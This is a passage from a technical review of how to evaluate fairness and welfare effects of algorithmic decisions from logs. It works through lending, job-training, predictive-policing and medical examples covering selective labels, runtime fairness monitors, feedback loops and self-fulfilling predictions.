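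It is often more useful to ask what would change the conclusion. The two shares of approved repayers are equal when x(R) is twice x(B). Since the lender refused 400 people in R and 700 in B, refused applicants in R would have to be 3.5 times as likely to repay as those in B. Below that ratio, the lender approved a larger share of R's would-be repayers than of B's. An evaluator who finds a ratio of 3.5 implausibly high can therefore conclude that R does better on this metric, without a precise estimate of x. Anyone who disagrees would have to argue that the ratio could be 3.5 or higher.

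### Comparing the rule in use with another rule

A change in average utility can be easier to measure than the average itself. Suppose a stricter rule would refuse 100 of the people in R whom the lender now approves, of whom 60 repaid and 40 defaulted. With a wrongful refusal valued at −1, each repayer's utility would fall from 1 to −1 and each defaulter's would rise from −1 to 0. The total change is −120 + 40 = −80, so average utility in R would fall by 0.08. This figure is exact because everyone whose decision would change has a recorded outcome, even though the average itself could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.36. The calculation assumes that the weights are right and that the new rule would not alter how other people behave.

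The logs can't show how a looser rule would affect B, because they don't record whether the people refused would have repaid. If the lender approved 100 more people in B, each would gain 2 if they repaid and lose 1 if they defaulted. B's average could change by anything from −0.10 to +0.20, and it would rise if more than a third of the 100 repaid. To find out how many would repay, the lender would have to lend to some people like them, for instance by approving a random share of those it now refuses.

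Logs therefore show the effects of approving fewer people much better than the effects of approving more. This is unfortunate, because people who think a lender treats a group unjustly usually want it to approve more applicants from that group.

### When the log has an outcome for everyone

Decision logs can pose difficulties even without selective labels. Suppose an employment service has outcomes for everyone and sent 200 of 1,000 jobseekers from one group to training. A year later, 130 of those 200 were in work, as were 400 of the other 800. The log identifies the group's welfare level, measured by employment, as 53%.

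The decision effect remains uncertain. Between 130 and 930 people would be in work if everyone had been trained, and between 400 and 600 if nobody had. The average effect of training on the chance of being in work is therefore between −47 points (13% minus 60%) and +53 points (93% minus 40%). Bounds calculated this way for any yes-or-no outcome are always 100 points wide and include zero, however much data there is. So even a log that records everyone's outcome cannot show by itself that training helped a group on average.

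Among the trained jobseekers, 65% were in work, compared with 50% of the others. But the service may have picked people who would have found jobs anyway. Ruling this out requires something beyond the log's numbers, such as a good reason to think that the recorded features explain who was picked, or cases assigned more or less by chance to officials who differ in how readily they offer training.

### Filling in missing outcomes

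In practice, people who build and check scores rarely report bounds. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two common alternatives in lending. The "known good-bad" approach means building and testing the model on approved applicants alone, as if they were the whole population. Reject inference means estimating what refused applicants would have done and including those estimates in the analysis.

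Valdrighi and colleagues show that evaluating a lender using only approved applicants can fail badly. Equality of opportunity compares the share of creditworthy applicants accepted in each group. Among accepted applicants, that share is always 100%, so the gap is always zero, and an evaluator using it would clear every lender, no matter how many creditworthy people it turned away. Other measures fail less completely. In the running example, the same share of approved borrowers is creditworthy in both groups, but if 40% of the refused applicants would have repaid, 64% of all applicants in R are creditworthy and 52% of those in B.

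This matters even more if a program adjusts the lending rule to shrink the measured gap. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants gain a point of credit score when they repay and lose one when they default. Three programs meant to balance profit and fairness measured equality of opportunity only among accepted people, so the measured gap was always zero and they had no gap to correct. They left true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, compared with 0.38 for a program that ignored fairness.

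Filling in the missing outcomes avoids this trap but brings in the errors of whatever model does the filling. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how these errors affect the gap. Let r be a group's refusal rate, and let e be the model's average error among the refused, meaning its predicted repayment rate minus the true one. For the gap in overall creditworthiness,

gap after filling in = true gap + r(R) × e(R) − r(B) × e(B)

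Suppose the model predicts that 40% of refused applicants would repay in both groups. That is correct for R, but 60% of B's refused applicants would repay, so e(R) = 0 and e(B) = −0.2. With these predictions filled in, R appears 12 points more creditworthy than B (64% against 52%), when B is actually 2 points ahead (66% against 64%). The error term, −0.7 × (−0.2) = +0.14, adds 14 points to the true gap of −2, giving an apparent gap of +12.

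Even equal errors cancel out only if the refusal rates are also equal. If the model underestimated repayment by 20 points in both groups, the apparent gap would still be 12 points, but the true gap would be 6. The lender relies on the model for 70% of group B and only 40% of group R, so the same error lowers the estimate for B more.

The formula for equality of opportunity is a little different, because the error changes the number of people in the denominator. If 60% of refused applicants in B would have repaid, the lender approved 36% of B's would-be repayers (240 of 660), but the filled-in data would give 46%. For a metric that counts correct decisions, the error term has the opposite sign from the one for creditworthiness. A model that underestimates repayment among B's refused applicants therefore makes the group look less creditworthy and the lender's refusals look more accurate. An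 evaluator could easily read the second mistake as confirmation of the first.

Valdrighi and colleagues also show when the filled-in figure is good enough. The true gap in creditworthiness is tolerable if the apparent gap and the error term, e, are each at most half of what the evaluator would tolerate. But e depends on outcomes nobody saw, so they estimate it from accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. This works only if people of every kind have had some chance of acceptance, so their program keeps approving some doubtful applicants. In the lending simulation, it reduced the true gap to 0.03, but the lender's reward was 1,246, compared with about 1,625 for the program that ignored fairness. That is a substantial loss, though its exact size doesn't mean much because the rules for how credit scores change were made up.

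### An improvement that does not depend on the missing outcomes

So far, missing outcomes have made it impossible to say much about who gains and who loses, but we can sometimes use a log to prove that a rule is worse than an alternative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) establishes when this is possible without assuming anything about why some outcomes are missing. Such comparisons also matter legally, because US employment law can prohibit a selection procedure if another would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

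A lending rule can be judged by three numbers: the share of wrong decisions in each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' approval rates. A wrong decision is an approval of someone who would default or a refusal of someone who would repay. One rule beats another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The rules that no other rule beats make up the fairness-accuracy frontier.

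The test assumes that the deployed rule decided correctly wherever an outcome is missing. A refused applicant with no recorded outcome, for example, counts as someone who would have defaulted, so any alternative rule that approves that person is treated as wrong about them. If the deployed rule is still off the frontier under this assumption, its shortfall must come from cases with recorded outcomes.

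Suppose a score recommends refusing everyone with a short credit history, but loan officers make the final decisions and often ignore it. Each group of 1,000 applicants includes 100 such people. In each group, the officers refused 30 of them and approved 70, of whom 60 repaid and 10 defaulted. The score's recommendation was therefore wrong for at least 60 people. A rule that approved all 100 would be wrong for at most 40, the 10 who defaulted and the 30 who were refused, even if all 30 would have defaulted. Replacing the score's recommendation with this rule cuts the error rate by at least 2 percentage points in each group. It also adds 100 approvals to each group, so the gap in approval rates doesn't change.

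This works only when the numbers are lopsided. If the officers had approved only 60 of the 100 people, and 50 had repaid and 10 had defaulted, each rule could be wrong about 50 people and the log would guarantee nothing.

Under the theorem's conditions, if the deployed rule fails the test, one alternative lowers the error rate in both groups without widening the approval gap. The same alternative does this for every possible set of missing outcomes, so choosing it doesn't require knowing which set is the true one. It uses only the recorded features, not the applicant's group, and no other rule with an equal or smaller approval gap can guarantee a larger improvement for both groups. Passing the test shows only that the deployed rule might be on the frontier.

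The result requires, among other conditions, some recorded repayments and some recorded defaults for practically every kind of applicant. A lender with a strict cutoff does not meet this condition because it never lends to people with low scores. The theorem suits systems in which officials see a score but don't always follow it. It also describes what unlimited data would show, and Liu, Molinari and Velez are still developing the statistical procedure for applying the test to a finite sample.

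Reducing errors can also reduce welfare, because the theorem gives wrongful refusals and mistaken approvals equal weight. In the example, approving all 100 people in each group would at worst lead to 60 repaid loans and 40 defaults. If a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower and a default −5, the worst case is a loss of 140 in each group compared with refusing everyone, even though the error rate has fallen in both. A rule can also be on the frontier when another rule is more accurate for both groups, if the more accurate rule has a wider approval gap. Anyone persuaded by the levelling-down objection will therefore want to look at the accuracy figures separately.

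Coston and colleagues looked for less discriminatory alternatives in 2021, but they had to assume that the recorded features accounted for any link between who was selected and how those people would have turned out. The 2026 theorem removes that assumption for one combination of metrics. Liu, Molinari and Velez show that, under a similar assumption, the whole frontier is identified, including for other measures of accuracy and fairness.

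### Monitors that follow a system as it runs

An evaluator can also analyse the log continuously with a runtime monitor, a program that reads each decision as it happens and updates an estimate of some fairness metric. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), built monitors that need no access to the system's internal workings, so they suit an outside regulator. After each event, the monitor gives an interval that contains the metric's true value with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. In their experiments, each update took less than a millisecond on average.

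To track the gap in approval rates, a monitor counts applicants and approvals in each group and calculates a margin of error from a standard inequality. With 1,000 applicants from each group in the running example, the estimated gap is 30 percentage points, plus or minus 8.6, at 95% confidence. With 100,000 from each group, the margin would be 0.86 points. These figures assume that the system behaves the same way throughout, so retraining the model would invalidate them.

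Equality of opportunity is harder, and Henzinger and colleagues call it "tricky to monitor" because it depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid. They rewrite the share of would-be repayers approved as

(repayment rate among approved × approval rate) / repayment rate among all applicants

and assume that the evaluator knows the denominator for each group. In the running example, the numerator is 0.48 for R and 0.24 for B. The denominator is exactly what selective labels hide, and the log shows only that it lies between 0.48 and 0.88 for R and between 0.24 and 0.94 for B. If the evaluator enters 0.64 and 0.52, the monitor will settle on a gap of 29 points. If the evaluator enters 0.80 and 0.40, it will settle on zero. In both cases the margin of error shrinks steadily as applications come in, which could give a false sense of security to someone who had forgotten where the denominators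 came from.

A confidence level of 95% can also mean two things. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pointwise from uniform guarantees. A pointwise guarantee means that each interval, taken on its own, has at least a 95% chance of being right, while a uniform guarantee means there is at least a 95% chance that every interval is right, including all future ones. The difference matters to a regulator who plans to step in the first time a monitor signals a problem, because a monitor with only a pointwise guarantee will almost certainly produce a wrong interval if it runs for long enough. A uniform guarantee limits the chance of ever producing one to 5%, but its intervals are wider.

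The 2025 paper also covers systems that are only partly visible, for example when the monitor has data on decisions and groups but not credit scores. This requires stronger assumptions, including that the system has run long enough to settle into a stable pattern. The paper defines fairness by what happens in the actual run, not by an average over possible runs. For example, a lender might toss a coin on its first day to choose which group to favour from then on. Averaged over both outcomes of the toss, the lender is fair, but it treats applicants unfairly whichever way the coin lands.

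Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, show that without assumptions about how a system behaves, a monitor can calculate the average of past decisions exactly but cannot infer anything about the long-run average. A system that has refused everyone so far might continue to do so or start approving everyone tomorrow, and its record to date would be the same in either case. Past averages can also hide recent changes. If a lender approved 50% of 10,000 applicants from a group and then only 30% of the next 1,000, the overall approval rate would still be about 48%.

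Cano and colleagues also study enforcers, which are programs that override decisions to keep a metric within a target range. One simple version approves the next case if the average so far is at or below the target, and rejects it otherwise. If a lender used this to raise group B's approval rate, it would lend to whoever applied next, including people who would probably default. This would improve the metric but leave some of those borrowers worse off.

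Some monitors track something closer to welfare. *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, for instance, covers the gap in average salary between two groups of new recruits, although that leaves out everyone the employer turned down. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) goes further. Its monitor tracks a "well-being function", which in the lending example is just the applicant's credit score, and estimates the current gap in average score between two groups while the lender's decisions are changing it.

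The monitor needs a rule for how each event changes a group's average score. In the lending example, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 1 and a default lowers it by 1, except at the ends of the scale, so the average of a group of N people moves by 1/N. The monitor takes each applicant's score and subtracts the changes that earlier loans made to the group's average. This gives an estimate of the starting average, and adding the changes back gives an estimate of the current one. The monitor needs no information about how the lender decides or how likely people are to repay. In simulations, its estimates matched the true gap between groups, and that gap was smaller in the long run when the bank only maximised profit than when it followed equality of opportunity.

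In the running example, if the 1,000 applicants were the whole of each group and nobody was at either end of the scale, the rule implies that lending would have raised the average score by 0.36 in R and 0.18 in B. These figures match the average utilities from the previous section, but only because the rule treats a refused applicant's score as unchanged. Someone turned down for a loan might miss a payment on something else, or borrow at a higher rate from another lender and default there, and the monitor would still count the change as zero. A credit score is also weak evidence of whether the borrower has a better job or can pay the rent.

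## Models of how decisions change the data and the people

Decisions can change both the people they affect and the data recorded about them. Apart from the credit-score monitor, the calculations so far assume that the next 1,000 applicants will be much like the last. *Performativity* is the tendency of predictions to change the outcomes or the population they describe once an organisation uses them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments may then cause the default.

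Performativity can work by four routes, which mislead an evaluator in different ways.

| What the decision changes | Example | How the log can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The person's outcome | A high interest rate pushes a borrower into default | The default looks like a correct prediction |
| The person's later features | A default lowers the borrower's credit score | The next application looks riskier, partly because of the first loan |
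| Who applies | People who expect a refusal stop applying | The approval rate rises although nobody new gets a loan |
| Which data the organisation collects | Police record crime where they patrol | The most heavily patrolled area appears to have the most crime |

### How lending changes credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled the effect of one round of lending on a group's average credit score. Let p be the chance that an applicant with a given score repays. If the lender approves the applicant, the expected change in their score is

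(gain from repaying) × p − (loss from defaulting) × (1 − p)

If the lender refuses, the score stays the same on average. The change in the group's mean score is the sum of the expected changes for everyone approved, divided by the size of the group.

In the paper's simulations, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes off 150. The break-even repayment rate is therefore

75p − 150(1 − p) = 0, so 225p = 150, so p = 2/3

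Lending raises a group's mean score if more than two-thirds of its borrowers repay, and lowers it if fewer do. Banks usually need a higher repayment rate than this, because a default can cost them the whole loan while a repayment earns them only the interest. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. If it costs ten times as much, the bank needs 91% to repay. A bank that cares only about profit will therefore approve only people whose scores it expects to rise, and will refuse some people whom a loan would help.

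A fairness requirement can therefore help the group. As the bank approves people with lower scores, the group's mean score at first rises faster than under the profit-maximising rule. But borrowers with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying pull the mean down, and if the bank approves enough of them, the group ends up worse off than if it had received no loans.

The running example shows how this can happen. With these point values, the lender's current rule raises the mean score by 18 points in group R and 9 in group B. Suppose the lender must now equalise approval rates and does so by approving another 300 people in B.

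| Extra borrowers in B who repay | Repayment rate among all 600 borrowers in B | Change in B's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 240 of 300 | 80% | +18 |
| 200 of 300 | 73% | +9 |
| 160 of 300 | 67% | 0 |
| 120 of 300 | 60% | −9 |

If 180 of the extra borrowers repaid, B's mean score would still rise, but by less than the 9 points it gains under the current rule. Liu, Dean and colleagues call this "relative harm", and they call a fall in the mean score "active harm". Both are deployment effects, but relative harm compares the fairness rule with the profit-maximising rule, while active harm compares it with not lending to the group at all. As with any looser rule, the lender can't tell from its log which row of the table is right.

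Liu, Dean and colleagues also ran the model on a 2003 sample of 301,536 US credit scores, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal approval rates lowered the Black group's mean score. The bank chose the common approval rate that reduced its profit least, and because white people made up 82% of the simulated population, that rate was close to the one it would have chosen for them alone. Equality of opportunity did not lower the Black group's mean score, and changed it about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the rules lowered the group's mean.

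These results don't favor equality of opportunity, or count against equal approval rates, in every case. The paper also proves that equality of opportunity can lead a bank to lend too much to a disadvantaged group, or to lend it less than a purely profit-seeking bank would. If the bank underestimates a group's creditworthiness, it lends that group too little to begin with, so either requirement is more likely to help.

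Like the credit-score monitor, the model assumes that refusals leave scores unchanged on average. If a refusal did as much harm as losing 30 points, a loan would be the better outcome for anyone with more than a 53% chance of repaying ((150 − 30) / (75 + 150)). The model can include this harm, but someone has to estimate it. The 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting are also assumptions, so the simulation shows only that equal approval rates could have this effect.

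If a lender can predict these changes well, it has more direct options than a fairness metric. Liu, Dean and colleagues suggest maximizing the disadvantaged group's expected score while limiting lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that lets the user cap the probability of producing a model with an unfair long-term impact.

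### Who applies

Suppose the lender would refuse 700 people in group B, but 400 of them hear about its record and stop applying. The lender still approves the same 300 people, now out of 600 applicants instead of 1,000, so B's approval rate rises from 30% to 50%. B's average utility per applicant, counting refusals as zero, rises from 0.18 to 0.30. The gap with group R falls from 0.18 to 0.06, although nobody in B has gained anything. If a lender instead becomes more welcoming, new applicants with weak credit may lower its approval rate even as it makes more loans.

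*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, gives changes in who chooses to apply as one reason a lender has to keep checking its system for fairness. If the lender also retrains its model on recent applicants, a group whose members have begun to apply less often may have less and less influence on the model. Fybish and Susnjak describe such loops, in which a group's share of the data shrinks with each round and in extreme cases disappears.

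One remedy is to divide by everyone in the group who could have applied, not just those who did. In the example, this gives 0.18 both before and after. The lender's log doesn't record how many people could have applied, so an evaluator would need census data or a survey. Even then, this measure would not separate the lender's influence on applications from other causes, such as changes in the economy.

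People may also change what they report. A patient who knows that a hospital gives extra follow-up care to high-risk patients might exaggerate their symptoms, which would change the recorded features but not the patient's health.

### Patrols and recorded crime

Police forces in several countries have used software to predict where crime will happen and to send patrols there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models what happens when the software is updated with the crimes those patrols discover. The model is an urn containing red balls for area A and black balls for area B. The proportion of each colour represents the software's current estimate of that area's share of crime. Each day a police officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area it stands for. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour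 goes into the urn.

Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues take the goal to be patrols in proportion to crime, which would mean about 48% in A and 52% in B. Instead, the share of patrols going to B tends to 100%. With a red balls and b black ones, the chance that the next ball added is red is

0.10a / (0.10a + 0.11b)

This is always slightly less than the current share of red balls, a / (a + b). Area A's share therefore tends to fall, so police visit A less often and record fewer crimes there, and its share falls further. Eventually all patrols go to the other area, even though crime in the two areas differs by only one percentage point.

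If the two areas have exactly the same crime rate, there is no such drift, but the software still doesn't learn that they are equal. The long-run split is random, and its probabilities depend on the starting balls in the urn, which represent past records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

Ensign and colleagues simulated this with data from Oakland, California. They started the urn with past police records for the two areas with the most recorded incidents, and used survey-based estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them.

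The software goes wrong because it counts crimes without allowing for how many patrols were looking for them. The correction discards each discovered crime with a probability equal to its area's share of patrols. Suppose area A gets 90 of every 100 patrols, area B gets 10, and both have a crime rate of 10%. The police record nine crimes in A and one in B. Discarding 90% of A's crimes and 10% of B's leaves 0.9 in each area on average, which correctly shows them as equal. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn appeared to settle at the right proportions. Applying the same filter to the data going into PredPol, a commercial policing program, also helped, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

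Crimes that residents report are less of a problem, because residents can report them no matter where police patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives area A 46.4% of patrols instead of the correct 47.6%. It gives the first of the two Oakland areas about 60% instead of 56.7%. These errors are small, but the calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate.

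The correction similarly assumes that police record the same share of offences per visit in both areas. If they record a larger share in one area, the corrected data will still contain that bias. The paper acknowledges that there is considerable evidence against both assumptions and that the correction may not work without them.

Benefits agencies could have the same problem. If an agency chose which claims to review by counting the errors it had found in earlier reviews, it would find more errors wherever it looked more often. It could then put one group through a growing number of stressful reviews, and its records would seem to justify them. The agency could avoid this particular loop by using the number of errors per review instead, provided it kept reviewing some claims of every kind.

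### Why a fair predictor may not stay fair

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that fairness metrics can change even if the population stays exactly the same. Many of these metrics depend on outcomes, and outcomes depend partly on decisions. For people with given features, let q be the share who get a loan. The share who achieve some outcome is then

(1 − q) × (share who would achieve it without a loan) + q × (share who would achieve it with one)

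The purpose of introducing a predictor is to change q. If loans affect outcomes, changing q also changes the outcomes that an evaluator uses to check the predictions.

In their example, the outcome is becoming a homeowner. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants and 80% of high-income applicants would buy a home. A loan multiplies the odds by ten, which raises these figures to 81% and 98%. At first, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants, so 45% of all low-income applicants become homeowners (0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 81%). A predictor based only on income classifies low-income applicants as unlikely to become homeowners. This is correct for 55% of them in both of the groups being compared, so the predictor meets one part of the standard that predictive values should be equal across groups.

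Now suppose loan officers respond to the predictor by helping low-income applicants from the group with fewer high earners, and approve 90% of them. About 76% of these applicants become homeowners, so the prediction that they won't is right for only 24% of them, while it is still right for 55% in the other group. By this standard the predictor has become unfair and less accurate, because more people in the disadvantaged group have homes.

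Mishler and Dalmasso show only that a metric may change, since two groups could in principle be affected equally. Statistical parity of the predictions doesn't change at all, because it doesn't depend on outcomes. Zezulka and Genin stress that this loss of fairness is the foreseeable result of using the predictor for its intended purpose. Their forecast for Switzerland allows for changed decisions but assumes there are no other kinds of feedback.

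Mishler and Dalmasso recommend using potential outcomes instead. An evaluator could compare the predictions with whether applicants would become homeowners without a loan. Among low-income applicants, 30% of each group would, however many loans the group receives. However, the evaluator has to estimate this outcome for people who got a loan. Zezulka and Genin also point out that even a stable metric of this kind does not show whether the policy reduced or increased inequality. It would give the same result whether the loan officers approved 90% of the disadvantaged applicants or none.

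### Accurate predictions that make patients worse off

A prediction can also come true because of what people do about it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with advanced cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they usually die sooner. But these are the patients whose tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

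As an example, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and the centre used to treat all of them.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months if treated | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Alive after six months if untreated | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Under the new policy, the number of survivors falls from 120 to 100. All 20 extra deaths are among patients with fast-growing tumours, and the other patients still suffer side effects from a treatment that doesn't extend their lives.

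The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because withholding treatment has widened the difference between the two kinds of patient. If the centre had instead treated only those with fast-growing tumours, all 120 patients would have survived and 100 would have avoided the side effects, but the AUC would have stayed at 0.60. Choosing the policy with the higher AUC would therefore mean choosing the one that causes more deaths.

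van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is not a freak result. If a treatment helps every kind of patient and doctors give it only to those with good predicted outcomes, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. This is true however accurate the model was to begin with. The proof covers a simple case, in which the model adds a single yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. But in the paper's numerical experiments, harmful policies with a rising AUC appeared without extreme treatment effects.

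*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies a form of life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If this rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, fewer of them may survive. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because these patients never receive it.

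Predictions can also obstruct learning without changing whether anyone lives or dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment because of a prediction that a patient will die, and the patient would have died anyway. The prediction did no harm, but the record looks the same as one for a patient whom treatment would have saved.

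### What an accuracy dashboard can miss

Organisations often monitor a deployed model by tracking its accuracy on a dashboard, and investigate or retrain it when accuracy falls. The results for radiotherapy show why this can be a mistake. Accuracy may even fall because the model is helping people. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge and gives those patients extra care. If the care works, many of the predicted readmissions don't happen, and the model's measured accuracy falls.

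In the simple case that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on two further facts.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good predicted outcomes | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with good predicted outcomes | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
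| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |

A dashboard with only the AUC therefore can't show whether the decisions help or harm people. The organisation also has to record how it made decisions before deployment, which it may not think to do once the old procedure is gone.

Calibration is more informative. A model is calibrated if, for example, 50% of the patients it predicts have a 50% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survived after deployment. This gap would be a clear warning, but because it comes from a before-and-after comparison, a change in the hospital's staff or patients could also produce it.

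Good calibration isn't necessarily reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed the outcome it predicts for any kind of patient, and conclude that such a model is useless for making decisions. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model can do good without changing the outcome it predicts. Treating only patients with fast-growing tumours would have left survival unchanged and the model calibrated, but spared 100 people the side effects.

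Retraining can remove the warning. If the medical centre retrained its model on the new data, it would predict 30% survival for untreated patients with fast-growing tumours and would be calibrated again. It would predict survival wrongly for 30% of patients, down from 40% before deployment. Much of the research that Fybish and Susnjak review is about finding models that are stable, meaning that retraining on the data they produce would give the same model again, or that have the lowest possible prediction error on those data. Neither property implies that the people affected are doing well. A model that leads doctors to withhold treatment can have both properties, because withholding treatment makes deaths easier to predict.

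### Evidence from real systems

The models show that these effects are possible, but none of the four main papers followed a deployed system to see whether the effects occurred. Liu, Dean and colleagues used real credit scores but assumed how they would change, and Ensign and colleagues used real police records with simulated patrols. Mishler and Dalmasso used synthetic data on loan applicants, and van Amsterdam and colleagues used proofs and numerical experiments.

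There is much less direct evidence than theory. Fybish and Susnjak point to medical research finding that harmful self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions affected whether patients survived. More evidence is hard to find in ordinary decision logs. If borrowers whom a bank labels high-risk default more often, the log doesn't show whether the label caused the defaults or the bank was right about the borrowers.

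Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that separates these explanations. Before deploying a model, an organisation assigns predictions by coin toss, acts on them, and compares the outcomes of the two resulting groups. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond random variation must come from the prediction and how people responded to it.

The paper also estimates how many people such a test needs. If s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them, the number in each group is

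N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

If one label leads to a good outcome for 80% of people and the other for 70%, N is about 144. If the rates are 80% and 79%, N is about 12,500. With that many people, a test would detect the effect only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of people available. A small agency could easily have too few people to detect an effect, and even a one-point effect can matter a great deal when a system decides millions of cases.

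Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset designed to study whether predictions change outcomes, so they adapted one from an online fashion shop that had randomly varied where on the page it placed recommended items. They treated the placement as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Their test found an effect for men's fashion (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men's fashion was negligible, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. This shows that the test can work on real data, but placing an item on a web page has little in common with predicting whether someone will repay a loan or survive an illness.

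A negative result would not rule out performativity either. If a label helped half the people who received it and harmed the other half by the same amount, the averages would match and the test would show no effect. The test could also miss outcomes such as long-term unemployment, which take a year or more to appear.

The most serious obstacle is ethical, because no hospital should tell doctors at random that patients are going to die. Fybish and Susnjak discuss a milder approach, in which an organisation keeps some people outside the model's influence and uses their outcomes for comparison. This can still be objectionable if it means withholding help that the model would have recommended.

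In lending, the coin-toss test would mean granting or refusing loans at random, then comparing the two groups of applicants on an outcome that exists for everyone, such as income or insolvency. The difference would be the average effect of getting a loan instead of a refusal. This is a decision effect, not the effect of deploying the scoring system.

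## Estimates that adjust for the recorded reasons for each decision

Random decisions make the people who get each decision alike on average, but few organisations decide at random. The simplest substitute is to compare people who had the same recorded features but got different decisions. This works if the records contain every reason for the decision that also affects people's welfare.

The employment service discussed earlier sent 200 of 1,000 jobseekers to training. A year later, 65% of those 200 were in work, compared with 50% of the other 800. Suppose the service's log also records whether each person had worked recently.

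| | In work, with training | In work, without training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent work (400 people) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 180 of 250 (72%) | −2 points |
| No recent work (600 people) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 220 of 550 (40%) | +10 points |

The service gave three-quarters of its places to people who would probably have found jobs anyway, and this accounts for most of the 15-point difference. If the comparison within each row is fair, training everyone instead of no one would raise employment by 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 10 = 5.2 points. (With only 50 trained people in the second row, the 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The calculations below ignore this.)

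The comparison is fair if, among people with the same features, whether someone got training was unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Statisticians call this assumption unconfoundedness.

### Welfare under any decision rule

Under this assumption, records of one rule can show what a different rule would have done. Kasy gives a formula for social welfare under any rule d, where d(x) is the probability that a person with features x gets decision 1:

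W(d) = Σ [ E(v(Y) | D = 1, X = x) · d(x) + E(v(Y) | D = 0, X = x) · (1 − d(x)) ] · P(X = x)

The sum runs over every combination of features x. (The paper prints D = 1 in both terms, but the second should be D = 0.) The terms are:

- E(v(Y) | D = 1, X = x) is the average of v(Y) among people with features x who got decision 1, and the matching term with D = 0 covers those who got decision 0. Both come from the records.
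- d(x) and 1 − d(x) are the shares of such people who would get each decision under the rule being assessed. The evaluator chooses these.
- P(X = x) is the share of the population with those features.
- v converts a person's welfare into its contribution to social welfare.

The choice of v depends on a theory of justice. If v(Y) = Y, the formula gives average welfare. If v rises more slowly as Y grows, gains to badly off people count for more, as in the priority view. If v is 1 for people above a threshold and 0 for everyone else, the formula gives the share of people who have enough. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the averages needed to compare groups.

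Suppose the service gave all 200 places to people without recent work, so that d is 0 for the first row of the table and 1/3 for the second. The share in work would be

0.4 × 72% + 0.6 × (1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 40%) = 54.8%

That is 548 people, compared with 530 under the current rule and 528 if nobody received training, so the current rule has added only two jobs.

Real logs have too many features for a table like this, so Kasy suggests a flexible regression that predicts v(Y) from the decision and the features. The evaluator predicts v(Y) for each person under both decisions, weights the two predictions by the new rule's probabilities, and averages over everyone. A lender could do this only if someone had measured income, or another form of welfare, for refused applicants as well as borrowers.

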